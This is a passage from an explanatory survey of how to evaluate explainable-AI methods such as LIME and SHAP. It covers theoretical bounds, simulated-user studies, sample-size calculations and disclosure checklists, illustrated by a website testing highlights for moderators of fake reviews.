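R(A) is the accuracy the ideal agent would achieve if it saw only the moderators' decisions. Here it equals the moderators' own accuracy if they mistake fake reviews for genuine ones as often as they mistake genuine ones for fake. Better use of the reviews could add at most 12 points, so a five-point gain is possible. If the ideal agent were right only 81% of the time, the website could drop the claim without running the study. The behavioural value needs careful interpretation because it compares people who have the explanation with people who have none. In this study, random highlights would also have a behavioural value of two points.

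On the deceptive reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which highlights changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations gave the ideal agent almost no information beyond what it could get from people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say this analysis would have predicted the disappointing result, though they did it after the result was known.

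The bound can fail in practice for several reasons:

- People may know something that isn't in X. A doctor can see the patient as well as the scan. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether adding people's decisions to X improves the ideal agent's performance.
- No two reviews are identical, so an agent that learned from a list of labelled reviews could memorise every answer and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs, but grouping discards detail. Someone who reads the whole review might then beat the estimated limit.
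- The argument that explanations add nothing assumes one fixed model. A developer who wants to know whether her model is faulty is uncertain about the model itself, and an attribution can tell her something that the input and the prediction don't.

The ideal agent can also calculate how much an explanation reveals by itself, R(Z) − R(∅), where Z is the explanation without the input. On the hospital data, similar past cases revealed more than LIME or SHAP. But Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match what helps people, because an explanation that reveals little about the answer can still be useful if it shows people that the model is unreliable. They therefore reject Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to let people verify the answer.

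### Trying explanations on simulated users

Even when a task has room for improvement, there are usually too many explanation methods and settings to test with people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes narrowing them down with programs that stand in for participants. The researcher prepares cases containing exactly what a participant would see, along with the right answers. She trains one program for each kind of explanation and measures its accuracy on new cases. An explanation that doesn't help a program find the answer probably won't help a person.

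The paper compares these programs with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of explanation. In one task, they judged whether increasing a certain feature would raise a model's output. In the other, they judged whether missing ages in a model's training data had been replaced by the average, the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted.

| Shown with the data | Will the output rise? Program | Will the output rise? People | Are the data faulty? Program | Are the data faulty? People |
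|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 55.6% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |

The programs identified the right methods for both tasks. LIME was best for predicting the effect of a change and SHAP was among the best for finding the fault, so a single ranking of methods would have been wrong for one of the tasks. The programs were much less informative about how well people would do. A program with SHAP found every fault, while people with SHAP were right about two-thirds of the time. In the fault task, the program also scored nearly nine points higher with LIME than with predictions alone, but the corresponding difference among people was not statistically significant. The paper advises researchers to look only at large differences between programs and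 not to use a program's accuracy to predict people's accuracy.

If the model is fixed, an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, so a program that simulates a user can gain from one only because the program is limited. Its results will carry over to people to the extent that its limits resemble theirs. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds human limits into the simulated user. This user is a decision tree with at most two yes-or-no questions in a row, which learns from ten examples and rounds numbers to one significant figure. To imitate someone in a hurry, one version computes the combined effect of the features from only the two largest weights.

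Nofshin and colleagues also compared properties of attributions instead of named methods, because knowing that LIME beat SHAP on one task doesn't tell you which to use on the next. They constructed attributions that were as faithful as possible, sparse (with few non-zero weights), robust (similar for similar inputs), or both sparse and robust. In the simulations, the faithful attributions were best for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, and the robust ones were best for predicting the effect of a change. In forward simulation, the sparse attributions did as well as the faithful ones, and did better when the simulated user was in a hurry.

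They then ran the same tasks with people, who diagnosed or treated imaginary aliens with the help of an "alien researcher". The simulations had predicted 17 differences between kinds of attribution. Seven of these appeared among the 156 participants, and none was reversed. Thirteen appeared among the better-performing half of each group.

The second figure deserves less weight. Nofshin and colleagues selected the better half using the same scores they were comparing, which removes much of the variation between people and makes differences easier to detect. They had also chosen tasks in which the simulation showed clear effects, and on many of the test questions the simulated user did better with the favoured attribution. These choices make sense for a first demonstration, but they make agreement more likely than on an ordinary task. With a median of ten people per group, the study could also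 easily have missed a modest reversal.

The participants' written strategies show that people and programs can agree for different reasons. As expected, robust attributions helped people predict the effect of a change, but some of these people had ignored the attributions and worked out the rule from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that robust attributions were easy to ignore because they never changed. People did better than the program in the forbidden-feature task. They tended to check whether the feature's weight was exactly zero, while the program learned a higher cut-off and missed small effects.

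Language models could substitute for people in these tests, and they need no training for each task. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to evaluate concept-based explanations and cites earlier work in which their conclusions tended to correlate with those of human studies, but does not treat them as a replacement for people. Nofshin and colleagues point out that a language model may remember and apply a complicated explanation better than a person. Outside explanation research, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of AI agents with people in four countries and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies.

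The website's operators could use simulated moderators to narrow twenty candidate methods to two or three. It would be sensible to also keep one method that the simulation ranked low. If human moderators did well with that method, the operators would know not to trust the simulation next time.

### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest gain the study has to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

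n = 2(1.645 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² per group.

Here δ is the true difference in average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy. The 1.645 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% in a one-tailed test, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These are the results for σ = 0.173, which is close to the typical spread within the groups Baer and colleagues tested.

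| True difference | People per group |
|---|---|
| 8.6 points | 50 |
| 5 points | 148 |
| 2 points | 925 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. The website needs 148 moderators per group to test its five-point claim. It would need 925 per group to confirm the two-point gain from showing any highlights, so in a study of ordinary size that gain could easily be due to chance.

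The number of people per group also determines whether the study can refute the claim. Suppose moderators with real and random highlights are equally accurate, as in the invented study. With 148 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.9 to +3.9 points, which rules out a gain of five. With 50 per group, it runs from about −6.8 to +6.8, so the study is too small to rule out that gain.

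The formula can underestimate how many people a test needs. A one-tailed test can detect only improvement, but explanations sometimes make decisions worse. A two-tailed test of a five-point difference needs 188 people per group. The spread is also a guess until someone measures it, and it can be larger when an explanation helps only some people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, it was 0.237 among people who saw fully correct highlights, and at that spread a five-point difference needs 278 people per group. A pilot study gives a better estimate, and a pilot without explanations also supplies the human baseline that Guo and colleagues need.

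The sample size in the formula is the number of people, not the number of answers. Twenty answers from one moderator can't replace twenty moderators, because one person's answers reflect the same skill and habits. If everyone judges the same ten reviews, the result may also depend on those ten, however many people take part.

### Experts, invented tasks and short sessions

Few websites employ 300 moderators. With 20 per group and the same spread, the true difference would have to be at least about 13.6 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Alternatively, every moderator could use both real and random highlights, on different reviews and in random order. Comparing each moderator's results across the two conditions usually reduces the number of moderators needed, but what they learn under one condition can affect how they behave under the other.

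Crowd workers are easier to recruit than moderators but may lack their knowledge. Some highlighted words might mean something only to a person who has seen thousands of fake reviews. Crowd workers may also rely more on the model's explanations than experts do, as Xu suggested the public did in the dermatology experiments.

AIhub reports a study that avoided this problem by working with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial company. The analysts judged past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. They did no better with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method, Tree Interpreter, than with the model's score alone. The study was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time from their normal work. A later test with simulated users gave a similar negative result for Feedzai's task, which suggests that this easier kind of test could have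 shown the researchers what to expect.

Invented tasks are good for studying how people use an attribution. Nofshin and colleagues chose aliens because nobody has prior beliefs about alien health, so participants have to rely on the examples and the explanations. But moderators do have prior beliefs, and a useful attribution has to add something to them. An invented task can therefore show that people can use an explanation without showing that it would improve their work.

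The participants who treated aliens took a median of 18 minutes. People may not work out how to use an attribution in that time, and they won't get bored with it either. After several months, moderators might recognise patterns of highlighting that go with the classifier's mistakes, in which case a short study would underestimate how useful the highlights are. If they stopped looking at the highlights instead, a short study would overestimate it. The website could find out by repeating the comparison after moderators had used the highlights for a few months, as long as it kept a group without them.

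Ratings are much easier to collect than performance data because they don't require known right answers. In the paper-matching task that AIhub describes, most people who saw highlights from explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw none. The website should judge its claim by accuracy, and shouldn't count a method as useful if it failed to improve moderators' decisions, even if they rated it highly.

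### What to disclose

To repeat the study, a reader has to know how the researchers computed the highlights. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for this as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The website might fill it in as follows for the fake reviews.

| Item | What the website would report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the classifier, its training data, and its probability that a review is fake |
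| Features and display | words, with the ten largest positive weights highlighted in one colour |
| Reference input | an empty review |
| Meaning of a missing feature | the program deletes the word |
| Sampling of combinations | words added in random order |
| Mathematical properties | the weights sum to the difference between the full and the empty review |
| Approximation | number of orders sampled, random seeds and variation between runs |
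| Sanity checks | how far the weights change when the model's weights are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | at least one score for each |
| Known problems | interchangeable words share credit, and shortened reviews are unusual inputs |

The entries can be brief. In a worked credit-risk example, Sarpong and Commey say in one line that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and that SHAP therefore understates their joint effect. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar "explainability card", with one part describing the method and another giving its scores.

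Sarpong and Commey's checklist has no item for the users, the task or the control groups, so a study could complete it without anyone having used the attribution. Reports of user studies often leave out such details as well. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found many that omitted participants' characteristics, described the procedure unclearly or didn't specify the measures. A report on the moderators should add:

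- who took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what experience they had with the task and with AI
- what each group saw and was told, and how the researchers made the placebo
- the main measure and the smallest worthwhile gain, both fixed before the study began
- accuracy and time taken in every group, with intervals, and separate results for cases the model got right and wrong
- the methods that the researchers discarded during screening, and why
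- how many people the researchers excluded, and on what grounds.

Excluding participants can change what a result means. Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people and excluded the 131 who did not pass the comprehension checks, so their findings apply to people who could already read an attribution correctly. If nearly half of the website's moderators couldn't, the average gain across the whole team might be much smaller than the study suggested.
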